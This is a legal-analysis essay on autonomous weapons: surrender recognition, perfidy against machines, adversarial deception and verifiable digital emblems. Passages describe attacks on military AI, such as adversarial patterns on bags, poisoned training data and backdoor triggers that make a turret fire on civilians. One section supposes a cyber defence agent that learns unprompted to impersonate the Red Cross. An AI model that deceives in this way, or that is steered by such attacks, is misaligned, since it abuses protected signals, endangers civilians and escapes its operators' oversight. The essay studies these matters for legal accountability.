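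Some of the fixes he considers would replace the judgement with a simpler rule. One is to let the weapon attack only units that are firing, because they have clearly not surrendered. He expects enemy troops would quickly learn to stop firing whenever the machine was in range. This would be lawful, and they could still move into better positions. Another is a radio beacon that soldiers switch on to surrender, but irregular fighters would probably not have one. The machine would also still have to recognise raised hands, unless the law stopped protecting people who surrendered without a beacon.

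### From launch to impact

Sparrow concludes that the duty to recognise surrender depends largely on how long the weapon operates without human control. He calls a weapon "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check that nobody is surrendering. Some torpedoes may take up to 40 minutes to reach their target, and if a ship surrenders during that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. A "long leash" weapon may search a wide area for weeks and attack targets that nobody had seen when it was launched.

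The longer the delay between launch and strike, the more likely the target is to surrender in between. Suppose an enemy unit has a 1% chance of surrendering on any given day. The chance that it surrenders before the weapon strikes is about 0.03% for a torpedo that runs for 40 minutes, and 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, for a weapon that waits 30 days.

Sparrow points out that the risk should not keep growing in proportion to time, because surrendered troops normally leave the battlefield. If someone collects prisoners within a day, the 30-day weapon can hit only a unit that surrendered in the last day, so its risk stays at about 1%, which is still some 36 times the torpedo's. The 26% risk applies where nobody collects prisoners, which is most likely in areas where a force has sent machines because it cannot send people.

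Sparrow is undecided about the long leash. He thinks a commander could perhaps accept responsibility for the overall risk if it is low enough. But he also takes seriously the view that each person the weapon targets is owed an individual check, which an average calculated before launch cannot provide. A commander who knows that the weapon will fail to recognize most surrenders may also come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

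### Wood's reply

Nathan Wood, a military ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics ask machines to do something the law does not require. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, starts from the wording of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The fighter has to make his intention clear, so the enemy does not have to work out what he secretly intends.

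Wood adds that the recognised signals of surrender include, or come with, actions that make a person less able to fight, such as laying down a weapon. He argues that machines can reliably recognise these actions, and that some already do.

He also objects to judging a weapon in the abstract. The principle of distinction governs attacks, which fighters must direct only at lawful targets. A weapon with poor recognition is therefore unlawful in some places and acceptable in others, and commanders have to know where they can use it. The legal standard depends on the information reasonably available to them. It is higher for infantry clearing a trench, who may be able to hear that a man is badly hurt, than for the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot.

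Wood's argument about sincerity is more convincing than Sparrow's, at least where the danger is a wrongful strike. A machine can hold fire whenever someone clearly signals surrender, and resume only if that person does something hostile. Sparrow's three intentions describe what surrender is, but a machine can respect a surrender without determining whether the person has them.

This does not help the soldiers who suffer when the signal is false. A rule that accepts every signal will keep accepting false surrenders from the same unit. Sparrow notes that soldiers may attack people who appear to be surrendering when it is reasonable to conclude that they are feigning. A human could reach that conclusion after a unit has repeatedly feigned surrender, but Wood's argument does not explain how a machine would.

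The claim that machines already recognise surrender also needs better evidence. Wood's example is South Korean sentry guns, but he says in a footnote only that people claim the guns can do this, and he reports no error rates. A machine can probably detect a rifle on the ground, but that does not show whether the man beside the rifle has a grenade in his pocket.

Wood's point about available information also has a weakness. A commander can choose which sensors to put on a weapon, so judging him by what the weapon could detect might reward him for choosing worse ones. Wood partly anticipates this. He insists that a system's limits are no excuse, and that they restrict where a commander may use it.

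Sparrow and Wood disagree less than Wood suggests. Wood lists *Twenty Seconds to Comply* among works that confuse objections to a weapon with objections to a particular use of it, but Sparrow's leash is a way of distinguishing between uses. Wood also accepts that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless a force uses them in a way that makes this unnecessary. His example, a single strike that cannot hit anyone the first attack has wounded, is close to Sparrow's tight leash.

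### Raised hands and a rifle within reach

A soldier might walk towards an armed robot with his hands up and a rifle hanging across his chest. He has not yet done anything hostile. He may want to surrender and have forgotten the rifle, or be afraid to touch it. He may also be planning to use it once he is close.

Under a posture rule, the weapon holds fire based only on his raised hands. Under a sequence rule, he must stop when told to, put the rifle down, move away from it, take off his equipment and lie flat. The three men near Lyman did something similar, though they took off their equipment only after reaching the robot, which would have been dangerous for a human captor.

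| Who is approaching | Posture rule | Sequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, and understands the orders | Spares him | Spares him, but keeps him in the open longer |
| Sincere, but deaf, badly wounded or unable to understand | Spares him if he can raise his hands | He fails a step |
| Feigning, with a rifle | Lets him bring it close | He must give it up or fail a step |
| Feigning, with a hidden grenade | Lets him bring it close | He may pass every step |

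The posture rule mainly fails to protect the robot's owner and the soldiers behind the robot. It also fails to protect a man who sincerely surrenders but whose arms are too badly hurt to lift. The sequence rule fails to protect people who sincerely surrender but cannot follow the sequence, and it can still miss a well-hidden weapon.

Suppose 100 people approach with raised hands, and 80 of them are sincere. The posture rule accepts everyone, so 20% of those who reach the Ukrainian soldiers are feigning. Suppose also that 90% of the sincere people and 25% of the others complete the sequence. The sequence rule then accepts 72 sincere people and 5 who are feigning, so the share who are feigning falls to about 6%, a large gain for the soldiers who search the prisoners.

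However, 8 of the 23 people who fail are sincere. If the robot treated failure as permission to fire, it would kill them, whereas the posture rule would have spared them. A sequence of orders is therefore useful for deciding whom to let closer, but it is a bad basis for deciding whom to shoot. Someone who has clearly signalled surrender does not commit a hostile act by misunderstanding the next order. The robot can repeat the order, back away or call its operator, and should fire only if the person does something hostile. If feigning became common, the robot's owner would be under pressure to relax that rule, which would endanger people who sincerely surrender.

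Surrender is hard to recognize when a soldier is holding a rifle, because putting it down starts with the same movement as aiming it. The first order should be to stop, since he can obey that without touching the weapon. If he stops, the robot has some evidence that he is complying before it has to interpret his reach for the rifle. A soldier feigning surrender can also stop, but he then has to decide whether to give up the weapon while he is still some distance away.

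### Making surrender easier to read

Ukraine has tried to establish surrender signals in advance. In 2022 it published a video showing Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, a soldier can send a text message, arrange a time to leave the front, wait for the drone and follow it with his hands in the air, according to 404 Media. El Español reports that the programme's site has had millions of visits from Russia and handled thousands of requests.

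Published instructions reduce Sparrow's problem of context, because both sides know what the signal is. A treacherous soldier can also learn from them what to imitate, but this matters less if the instructions require him to give up his weapons, since he then loses most of his advantage. An appointment to surrender gives the operator a further reason to believe the signal, although someone could make one to lure a drone into an ambush. Appointments don't help a soldier who has no phone or who decides to surrender in the middle of an attack.

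Drones can give orders to enemy soldiers by loudspeaker. In a video published on 11 March 2026, a drone ordered Russian paratroopers to raise their hands and follow it, UNIAN reports. Four obeyed, and Ukrainian troops took them into custody. The order tested whether the men would comply, but as reported it did not require them to disarm, so a man with a hidden grenade could have followed the drone to the waiting troops.

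More orders would make the test stricter but slower. Horbatenko told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering. If that is true, a man who has to remove his equipment in the open may die because of the delay. One remedy is to have him drop his rifle at once, then lead him to cover, where he can complete the other steps before he meets any soldiers.

Stand-off distance gives the operator time. Suppose an order takes 5 seconds to play and a man needs another 5 to react. If the robot starts the order when he is 50 metres away and running towards it at 5 metres a second, he reaches it just as the operator learns whether he will stop. If it starts at 150 metres, the operator has 20 seconds left. A robot can also back away to keep its distance, unless it is guarding its position. The soldiers who will search the prisoners should be further back than the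 robot, out of grenade range.

In Ukraine, the person already operating the robot confirms the surrender. Sparrow sees two difficulties with requiring an autonomous weapon to get human permission to attack. The weapon would need permission for every attack, because if it needed permission only when it detected a possible surrender, it would still kill the people whose signals it had missed. It would also lose the ability to fight without communications or faster than a person can decide, which are two of the main reasons for building such a weapon.

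The operator sees the man through a camera and can't see under a coat any better than the machine can. But he can ask the man to open it, and he may remember that the same unit raised its hands yesterday. Recording the encounter would let investigators recognise a false surrender later and perhaps prosecute it. Sparrow notes that this too depends on the link, because if the weapon can't transmit and the enemy destroys it, the recording may be lost.

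## Whether deceiving a machine is perfidy: the false medical convoy

A soldier who feigns surrender to a robot deceives a person if someone is watching through the robot's camera. Lawyers disagree about whether feigned surrender can be perfidy when it deceives only software.

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, researchers in international law, open the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with a hypothetical case. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road and classifies it as medical. The vehicles are transmitting recognised humanitarian codes, moving as an evacuation would, and emitting digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and the system that controls the weapons accepts this. Minutes later the convoy launches loitering munitions, which cause casualties among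 the defenders. The vehicles had nobody aboard and were sent only to get as far forward as possible before attacking.

The case is difficult only because the second system accepted the classification without human review. If an officer had read the recommendation and agreed, the convoy would have deceived a person, and it would not matter whether that officer was among the casualties. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020) takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the expert study of cyber operations, in which a unit emails a false offer to surrender and ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. The sender breaks the rule against perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email.

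### The elements of Article 37

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, makes it unlawful to kill, injure or capture an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as an act that invites an adversary's confidence "to lead him to believe" that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else. The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence.

Transmitting false medical codes is clearly an act that invites confidence, though staying silent would not have been. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that the law does not require land vehicles to carry markings, so the lack of markings on a robot truck does not indicate what it is. They regard an underwater drone shaped like a fish as closer to camouflage than to perfidy, even if the enemy ignores it.

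The confidence must also concern protection under the law of war. Medical convoys have that protection, but a machine or a pilot may hold fire for other reasons. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a hypothetical case from NATO's cyber defence centre, hackers swap the two sides' symbols on an army's tracking system. The army's pilots receive conflicting information about who is where and suspend a strike on enemy artillery, as their rules of engagement require. The artillery then causes heavy casualties. The swap is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire.

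The same reasoning applies to any weapon whose rules are stricter than the law. If an armed boat only returns fire, someone who seizes it without shooting at it exploits its owner's policy rather than a legal protection.

The intent to betray belongs to the people who designed or sent the convoy, and it is easy to infer if they loaded the codes themselves. The result is also clear, since people were hurt. If the munitions had destroyed only machines, nobody would have broken Article 37, because, as Henderson and colleagues note, the article does not cover treachery that destroys a building or a car. As armies replace soldiers with robots, the rule will cover fewer of their losses.

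States disagree about which harms make a deception perfidious. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and White and colleagues report that both dispute this part of the rule, though they do not explain Israel's position. The United States does not count capture, according to Price, while the ICRC does. If the false convoy had surrounded a garrison and taken it prisoner without hurting anyone, the ICRC would consider that perfidy but the United States would not.

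They might also differ if the defenders had destroyed the convoy before it launched anything. Article 37 does not mention attempts. Price reports that an ICRC commentary includes them in the prohibition and that the Tallinn experts were split. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues that the law should prohibit attempts, because a ban that depends on the result does too little to deter fighters from feigning protected status.

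If the convoy had used its codes only to deliver fuel, it would have committed "simple perfidy", a term Kwik takes from Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy*. The term means falsely claiming legal protection to gain an advantage without killing, injuring or capturing anyone. Simple perfidy undermines trust, but Article 37 does not prohibit it.

### Whether software can have confidence

The remaining element is the "confidence of an adversary". The Tallinn experts disagreed about it when they considered a cyberattack on a pacemaker. In Price's version, hackers disguise malware as a manufacturer's update, the pacemakers of several enemy officials install it automatically, and the hackers then make the devices fail. Most of the experts thought this was perfidy, but others disagreed because they thought confidence requires a human.

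Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, agrees with the minority, mainly because of the law's wording. An adversary is someone who can be killed or injured, which rules out objects, and the Protocol refers to leading "him" to "believe" something. The American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that even if software could judge legal status, the commander would remain responsible for that judgement.

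Price thinks the best objection is that this makes the law arbitrary. The hackers commit perfidy if the pacemaker's owner has to approve the false update on his phone, because they have deceived a person, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, although he dies either way. Price replies that the officials were lawful targets anyway, so the wrong lies in abusing trust between people, and an automatic update abuses nobody's trust. He also argues that armies may lawfully use each other's passwords because everyone is expected to guard their own, and that computer systems should be treated similarly.

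White and colleagues propose a functional test of whether the signal induced the other side, human or machine, to act as the law requires towards something protected. In their view, a weapon that holds its fire because it has classified a convoy as medical has relied on the signal. They argue that the ban on perfidy exists to keep such signals reliable, and that a machine that decides in a person's place should count as an extension of that person.

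Their test does not require a recognisable signal either. An opponent might broadcast a signal that sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's classifier report a medical convoy. If he designed the signal to do this and exploits the result, they would treat the broadcast like a false red cross.

Kwik has changed his mind about this. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he tentatively preferred the view that Article 37 refers to a human, because machines only execute their programming, but he accepted that one could instead treat the machine as an extension of its owner's will. The 2026 article, which he co-wrote, takes the second view.

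Price has the stronger argument about the wording, but some of his other arguments fit the pacemaker better than the convoy. A pacemaker does not check whether an update has protected status, so it is odd to say the hackers exploited the law of war. The convoy's target did check, because someone had built it to spare medical vehicles. The comparison with passwords also fits the convoy poorly. Price says flags and emblems deserve more protection than passwords because they cannot work if an army hides them or keeps changing them. Medical codes must be public for the same reason.

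The convoy case also involves human trust, though it comes earlier. A commander who sets a weapon to spare anything transmitting medical codes has decided in advance to trust those codes. Price could answer that the commander never formed a belief about this particular convoy. The main question is probably whether that matters. If trust in the code is enough, the convoy betrayed a person, and the case requires no new legal theory about machines.

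Henderson and colleagues note that the Hague Regulations of 1907 remain the applicable treaty for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The Regulations forbid killing or wounding "treacherously". Price accepts that this word is broad enough to include deceiving a computer, but he thinks it is too vague to settle the question, because states have not used cyber weapons in war often enough to agree on what it means in cyber warfare.

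### The separate ban on misusing emblems

On either reading, the convoy's owners have probably broken another rule. The law forbids any improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, signs and signals, and CCDCOE describes this ban as absolute. It applies even if nobody is harmed. Price gives the example of sending a few soldiers forward under a flag of truce just to delay the enemy.

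It is hard to decide what counts as a signal. Recognised transponder codes probably do, but a way of driving probably does not. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether an email that falsely appears to come from an "@icrc.org" address breaks the rule if it shows no red cross. Price would settle this by extending the ban to any indication of protected status that appears authoritative.

His solution would cover much of the false convoy case, but not a convoy posing as ordinary civilian traffic, because civilians have no emblem. The dispute about software therefore matters most for feigned civilian status, where the ban on perfidy may be the only rule that applies.

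| What the convoy does, with only software deceived | Perfidy if only people can be deceived | Perfidy if induced restraint counts | Misuse of an emblem or signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends medical codes, then kills soldiers | No | Yes | Probably |
| Sends medical codes, then destroys only machines | No | No | Probably |
| Sends medical codes and only passes through | No | No | Probably |
| Makes the classifier report civilian trucks, then kills soldiers | No | Arguably | No |
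| Hides from the classifier, then kills soldiers | No | No, this is camouflage | No |

Using the civilian trucks is only arguably perfidy, because lawyers disagree about this disguise even when it deceives people. Henderson and colleagues cite the argument over the reported killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in 2008 by a bomb in what seemed to be a civilian vehicle. Some lawyers called it perfidy, and others replied that disguising a weapon as a civilian object is not perfidy.

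Hiding is also hard to distinguish from feigning when the deception is aimed at a classifier. A soldier may wear a pattern that stops the software from labelling him "soldier" without knowing whether it will label him "tree", "civilian" or even "Red Cross worker" instead. Kwik separates this from wearing a pattern designed to produce a protected label, because intent to abuse the law is much easier to prove when the pattern was designed for that purpose. An opponent who designed such a pattern could exploit this distinction by claiming that he only wanted to hide. Records of how he tested the pattern might disprove his claim, if anyone could obtain them.

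### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues argue that if this kind of deception were lawful, it would create a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully a weapon respects protected status, the easier it is for an enemy to exploit. Suppose 40 genuine medical convoys and 4 false ones use a road. A system that recognises medical signals half the time spares 20 of the genuine convoys and 2 of the false ones. If engineers raise its recognition rate to 95%, it spares 38 of the genuine convoys, but also nearly all of the false ones.

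White and colleagues think that machines' consistency is a greater weakness than soldiers' sympathy for the wounded, because a trick that works on one copy of a system works on every copy. They accept, though, that a machine's lack of sympathy could make it harder to deceive.

False convoys harm the weapon's owner, while sparing genuine ones mainly benefits the enemy whose wounded they carry. The owner will therefore be tempted to make the weapon ignore the codes. This gives the enemy a reason not to cheat, since his own wounded would suffer. The reason is weak if the enemy has few medical convoys, or if he imitates a humanitarian organisation and does not bear its losses.

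Watts warns that even one case of perfidy can permanently end humanitarian exchange between enemies. Distrust among soldiers has to spread from unit to unit, but one software update could remove the protection of medical convoys across a whole fleet of identical weapons.

Price foresaw the same danger in 2020. He imagined fighters wearing stickers that an autonomous weapon would classify as a red cross but people would not notice. Armies might then give up weapons that distinguish well between soldiers and civilians, or loosen the standards in their software. White and colleagues agree with Price about this incentive, but they would apply the rule on perfidy, while he would extend the rule on emblems.

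Neither remedy would do much to deter an enemy who does not expect to be caught. Sending a false medical convoy probably already violates the ban on misusing signals, and calling it perfidy as well would make the charge more serious without making the act easier to detect. If the convoy is uncrewed, there is nobody to capture and question. White and colleagues also expect states to claim that their system learned the deception on its own and that they did not foresee it. Disproving that would require access to the system and its design history.

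The legal classification still affects what a state can openly train its forces to do. A government that considers the trick lawful can put it in a manual, buy equipment for it and practise it in exercises, all of which it would have to hide if it considered the trick perfidy.

A force must still spare genuine medical convoys, so it cannot treat every code as false. It could keep an apparent medical convoy at a distance until someone has inspected it. Cryptographic proof of status would help verify signals, but it would not help identify ordinary civilians, who have nothing to transmit.

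### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

A false convoy makes a weapon hold fire. An opponent can also make it shoot at the wrong thing, which raises the legal question of who is carrying out the attack. An attacker must check that his target is lawful, take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and refrain if that harm would be excessive. Someone who only uses a countermeasure must take constant care to spare civilians, but he does not have to weigh their expected deaths against his military gain. If each side can say that the other was the attacker, both may fail to take the precautions required of an attacker.

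Kwik's answer depends on what the opponent wanted and what he could foresee. He distinguishes five aims.

| Opponent's aim | Effect on the machine | Is the opponent attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fires on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Wastes its fire, no matter on what | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee harm |
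| False negative | Ignores the opponent's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | Makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee harm |

Causing a military false positive can be lawful, because the owner's tanks are legitimate targets no matter whose weapon hits them, though the opponent still has to consider any civilians near them. Causing a civilian false positive is never lawful.

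Kwik illustrates it with a turret that guards a perimeter. At a market, an opponent hands out ordinary-looking bags printed with a pattern that deceives the turret's software, and the turret briefly fires on defenceless villagers. The opponent never touches the turret or fires a shot, but on Kwik's analysis he has attacked the villagers. The trick could also be very effective, because the turret's owner might withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise reliable turrets to quiet the criticism and, in a counter-insurgency, might lose local support.

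The opponent might argue that he only wanted the turret to waste ammunition. The deception would then be an agnostic false positive, which Kwik compares to the false intelligence Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War. That intelligence diverted German bombs from military targets, but some bombs fell on civilian neighbourhoods. This defence would not help him here, because he knew who would be carrying the bags. It would be stronger if he had painted the pattern on rocks in an empty field.

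A random drop in accuracy can also have foreseeable results. Suppose a turret sees 200 civilians a day and wrongly fires on 0.1% of them, or about one every five days. If an opponent's interference raises the rate to 2%, the turret will fire on about four a day. The opponent can expect deaths even without knowing which civilians it will fire on. The same interference in an uninhabited desert might harm nobody.

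The link between an opponent's interference and the resulting harm weakens with time. An opponent may poison a system's training data to make the weapon more aggressive, a month before its owner decides where to use it. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to expect the opponent to calculate civilian deaths in a battle that nobody has planned yet. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden flaw, also planted during training, that takes effect only when the system meets a chosen trigger. The opponent decides when to show the trigger and can see who is nearby, so Kwik considers a backdoor the most likely of these methods to count as an attack.

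He does not treat a false negative as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. He allows that others might, if it seriously damages the owner's military operations. He thinks a false negative adds little risk for civilians. That may not hold if the owner reacts by targeting more broadly.

The owner must still monitor the turret, step in when it goes wrong and make it as hard to deceive as he reasonably can. Kwik limits this to tricks that the owner could foresee and identify, and he may not be able to foresee or identify an invisible pattern on a bag. After the first shooting he would have much less excuse, because he would know that something at the market was deceiving his turret.

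### The Oslo Manual, the parry and whose civilians they are

Kwik builds on the *Oslo Manual*, rules that legal experts published in 2020. Under it, a hacker who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for how he uses it. If he gains only partial influence, he is responsible when he knowingly directs the weapon at a target of his choice, or when he intends it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees that it will become indiscriminate, he may have broken his duty of care, but the weapon's owner keeps the duties of an attacker.

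Kwik would treat the opponent as the attacker in that last case too, on practical grounds. The owner often cannot detect the deception before the weapon fires, so if the opponent has no duty to take precautions, nobody will take them. This argument is good when the opponent understands what his pattern will do, but weaker when he has copied a pattern that he has never been able to test on the weapon.

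William Boothby, an expert on weapons law, would excuse more than Kwik does. As Kwik reports his view, someone who redirects violence away from its intended target is making a "parry", and does not become an attacker unless he uses the weapon as his own. A soldier who sends a missile off course to save his unit has parried it, wherever it lands. Boothby asks whether the soldier wanted to choose a new target, so he may not consider him an attacker even if the soldier can see that the missile will land in a crowded street. Kwik would, because his test is whether the soldier knew what would happen.

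CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* adds a condition that could change the result for the turret. The Protocol defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". In one of the centre's cases, a state hacks an incoming missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood in the country that launched it, which the centre considers an attack. In another, a state steers a missile into a neighbourhood on its own territory, and its commander hopes to accuse the enemy of a war crime. The centre concludes that this is not an attack, because the state directed the missile at something under its own control.

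On that view, handing out the patterned bags is an attack on civilians if the turret's owner controls the market, but it may not be an attack at all if the insurgents do. The villagers die in both cases, and the purpose is the same. The insurgents would still have a duty to protect civilians under their control. Kwik's reading seems better here because it does not leave people with less protection against their own side's deceptions, though the centre's reading has more support in the words of the treaty.

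### Civilians who are not there

A careful designer might program a weapon to call off a strike when it detects too many civilians near the target. Kwik imagines an opponent who makes such a weapon detect dozens of people on the roof of a military compound when the roof is empty. Human shielding, which is unlawful, means using protected people to deter an attack. The opponent in Kwik's example deters the attack without using any real people.

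Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because the ban exists to keep civilians out of danger and nobody has put civilians in danger here. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live beside an arms depot when nobody does. But he accepts that one could reasonably argue the opposite.

Even if the trick is not shielding, it is not always a lawful ruse. If soldiers in the compound use the pause to kill someone, they have exploited an obligation to protect civilians, much as the false convoy exploited the obligation to protect medical transport. That could be perfidy on the functional reading, but not on the human-only reading unless an operator saw the false figures and cancelled the strike himself. Devitt's tank crew, whose hacked video feed showed civilians walking past, would be in the same position as that operator.

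An opponent who instead makes the compound's real guards look like civilians is feigning civilian status, which is closer to ordinary perfidy. Disguising the guards also affects the owner's calculation differently from inventing civilians, because it hides lawful targets rather than making a lawful strike look excessive.

In both cases, the danger to real people comes later. An owner who has cancelled several strikes because of phantoms may start to discount the civilians his weapon detects. If he assumes that half of them are false, he will count 20 real people on the next roof as 10. He could avoid this by checking the roof with another sensor, and the law already requires him to verify a target as far as feasible.

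### An AI that learns to pose as the Red Cross

In all these cases, a person chose to deceive. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who manages a defence technology company, consider deception that no person chose. Their subject is a cyber defence agent, software that detects attacks on a military network and chooses how to respond. It has attracted little legal concern because it doesn't fire weapons.

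The agent learns by trial and error to minimise the number of successful attacks. It might learn from past data that hackers attack Red Cross systems less often, or from online texts that the Red Cross has legal protection. It may also be able to create decoys, such as fake websites or servers. If making the army's network look like a Red Cross network reduces attacks from a law-abiding enemy, the agent has found an effective tactic that nobody suggested. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible, but they do not report a case or an experiment in which it happened.

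The disguise would not be perfidy, because no person intended to betray anyone's trust and a purely defensive disguise need not hurt anybody. The army would still have broken the ban on misusing emblems if the agent displayed a red cross. Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' ignorance is no defence, since the ban applies regardless of intent or result. Whether the disguise deceives a human hacker or an AI also makes no difference.

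If the agent had posed as a civilian company instead, they think the disguise would probably be lawful as long as it remained defensive. Posing as the enemy is less clearly lawful. Some lawyers think using the enemy's emblems is illegal only in support of an attack, while others think it is also illegal to use them to shield military operations.

Their main remedy is to add training in which people teach the agent which names, signs and internet addresses it must never imitate. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult because the agent can observe and do so many things. Even an agent that avoids every forbidden name might learn to imitate a humanitarian network's traffic pattern, which could deceive an enemy's AI just as well. Lawyers have not settled whether such traffic data counts as a protected sign. The operators would do better to record every identity the agent presents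 and have someone review the record regularly.

An uncrewed convoy could also learn, without anyone intending it, that sending medical codes stops enemy systems from firing. If it used the codes and then killed people, even White and colleagues would not call this perfidy, because their definition covers only deception that the designers or operators intended. That reasoning may not extend to a second convoy with the same software, because commanders who had read a report on the first would know what the software would do.

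## A digital emblem that machines can verify

Anyone who knows the right codes can transmit them, so an uncrewed convoy can use them to pose as medical. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem with a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge, but the ICRC intends it to protect the computers and data of hospitals and aid organisations from hackers. Putting something similar on vehicles or people would be a different and harder project.

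In 2022 hackers attacked servers holding the ICRC's data on more than 515,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The ICRC had already asked two research groups in 2020 to propose designs for a digital emblem, as Felix Linker recounts in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (2024). It chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which came from a joint centre of ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. Linker, a computer scientist, is its lead designer.

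### Issuing, publishing and checking an emblem

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner signs a message with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails.

Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes how the parts fit together. For a military hospital, the process would run roughly as follows:

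1. The hospital creates its keys and puts a fingerprint of its main public key in its website's security certificate. Public logs record such certificates, so the hospital cannot later deny having used the key or show different keys to different people.
2. An authority, such as the hospital's government, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain internet addresses and limit how long each emblem lasts.
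3. The hospital signs the emblem, a short file that lists the protected addresses and an expiry date. The one in Linker's example lasts 31 days.
4. The hospital publishes the emblem and its endorsements. One way is to put them in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses.
5. A military hacker who is considering the hospital's server as a target collects these files. His software checks every signature, confirms that the endorsements form an unbroken chain and that none has expired, and compares the server's address with those on the emblem.

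The software returns a grade instead of a yes or no. A signed emblem with no named issuer ranks low, one that the software can trace to an organisation ranks higher, and one that an outside authority has endorsed ranks highest. Each grade is also marked trusted or untrusted, depending on whether the hacker already trusts one of the keys involved.

This matters because the emblem has to work between enemies. Linker suggests that military units could rely on the public keys of their own country and its allies. But the hospitals that most need protection from those units belong to the other side and are endorsed by its government. The units would therefore classify those hospitals' emblems as endorsed but untrusted. Under the specification, the emblems still mark the hospitals as protected, even though no authority the units trust has endorsed them.

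A second endorsement from a body that both sides trust would help, and ADEM allows several endorsements. But the ICRC does not want endorsement to become a licence issued by a central body. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that no international body will control or authorise particular uses, just as none does for the painted red cross.

### Looking without being noticed

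An armed force will check for emblems only if the check does not warn its targets. If targets could detect the check, any military server could carry an emblem as an intrusion alarm, since whoever checked it would probably be about to attack. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the check to be undetectable, and compares it to looking at a red cross on a flag from a distance.

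Linker's 2024 solution was to have a protected computer send its emblem to visitors without being asked. Ordinary users receive it too and ignore it, so a hacker who connects looks like one of them. He can then check the signatures on his own machine. The specification also recommends using the lists of withdrawn certificates that browser makers distribute, so that he doesn't have to ask anyone about a particular certificate.

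Publishing the emblem in the domain name system is less discreet, because the hacker has to look it up. His request will usually pass through a large provider's server, which hides his address from the hospital. But the hospital may still see that somebody requested the emblem, which ordinary users have no reason to do. Fainchtein and colleagues accept this kind of check if the person making it can hide among enough others. Security companies could make that possible by fetching every known emblem daily, or the hacker could download thousands at a time so that no single request reveals his target.

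In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues work on the harder problem of concealing that any check took place, and they have built a prototype.

Keeping checks secret makes it harder to prove after an attack that the attacker knew about the emblem. According to Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, Philippe Stoll, who works on the project for the ICRC, says that the emblem cannot stop an attack but will prevent attackers from claiming that they did not know. A record could show that the emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker read it, because a check that leaves such evidence is no longer undetectable. This matters fairly little for armed forces because they have a duty to look for the emblem, as Fainchtein and colleagues note.

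### What a signature leaves open

ADEM stops an outsider from forging an emblem that traces back to a real authority. An outsider also cannot move a hospital's emblem to a military server, because the emblem lists the hospital's addresses. Linker and David Basin's original paper, *ADEM* (2023), finds that the design offers strong guarantees against an opponent who can interfere with network traffic. Such an opponent could still make a protected hospital look unprotected by damaging its emblem on the way to the person checking it, which makes the emblem invalid.

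A legitimate holder can misuse an emblem while its signatures remain valid. Linker requires issuers to mark only assets used solely for protected purposes, which excludes a server that a hospital shares with an artillery unit, but the cryptography does not enforce this rule. An emblem for a domain name also covers whatever computers the owner connects to that name, and these may change after the authority has given its endorsement.

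The designers answer that the signature identifies who issued the emblem, so a court could hold the issuer responsible. Linker also suggests watching how a marked computer behaves, to see whether its emblem is plausible. A server marked as a hospital's would arouse suspicion if it exchanged data with attack drones. But this check requires the judgement that a signature seemed to make unnecessary, and a machine that judged badly might attack a real hospital because its traffic looked odd.

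Signatures made with a stolen key look exactly like genuine ones. Fainchtein and colleagues require any authorisation system to allow for this, for example by letting issuers revoke keys or by using credentials that expire quickly. The thief can sign new emblems until the key's endorsement expires, so making the emblems short-lived is not enough. If the endorsement lasts a year and he steals the key after a month, he can use it for up to 11 months unless somebody notices. Restricting the endorsement to the hospital's own addresses would stop him from marking anything else, but ADEM makes this restriction optional.

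The most serious gap is that a state can endorse something that isn't entitled to the emblem. Linker gives the example of a government that marks its internet censorship equipment with the emblem. Each state decides who may use the emblem under its authority, so a government that sent out a false medical convoy could endorse the convoy itself. The signature would still be useful as evidence, because a government that had signed an endorsement for the vehicles could hardly claim that their software had learned the deception on its own.

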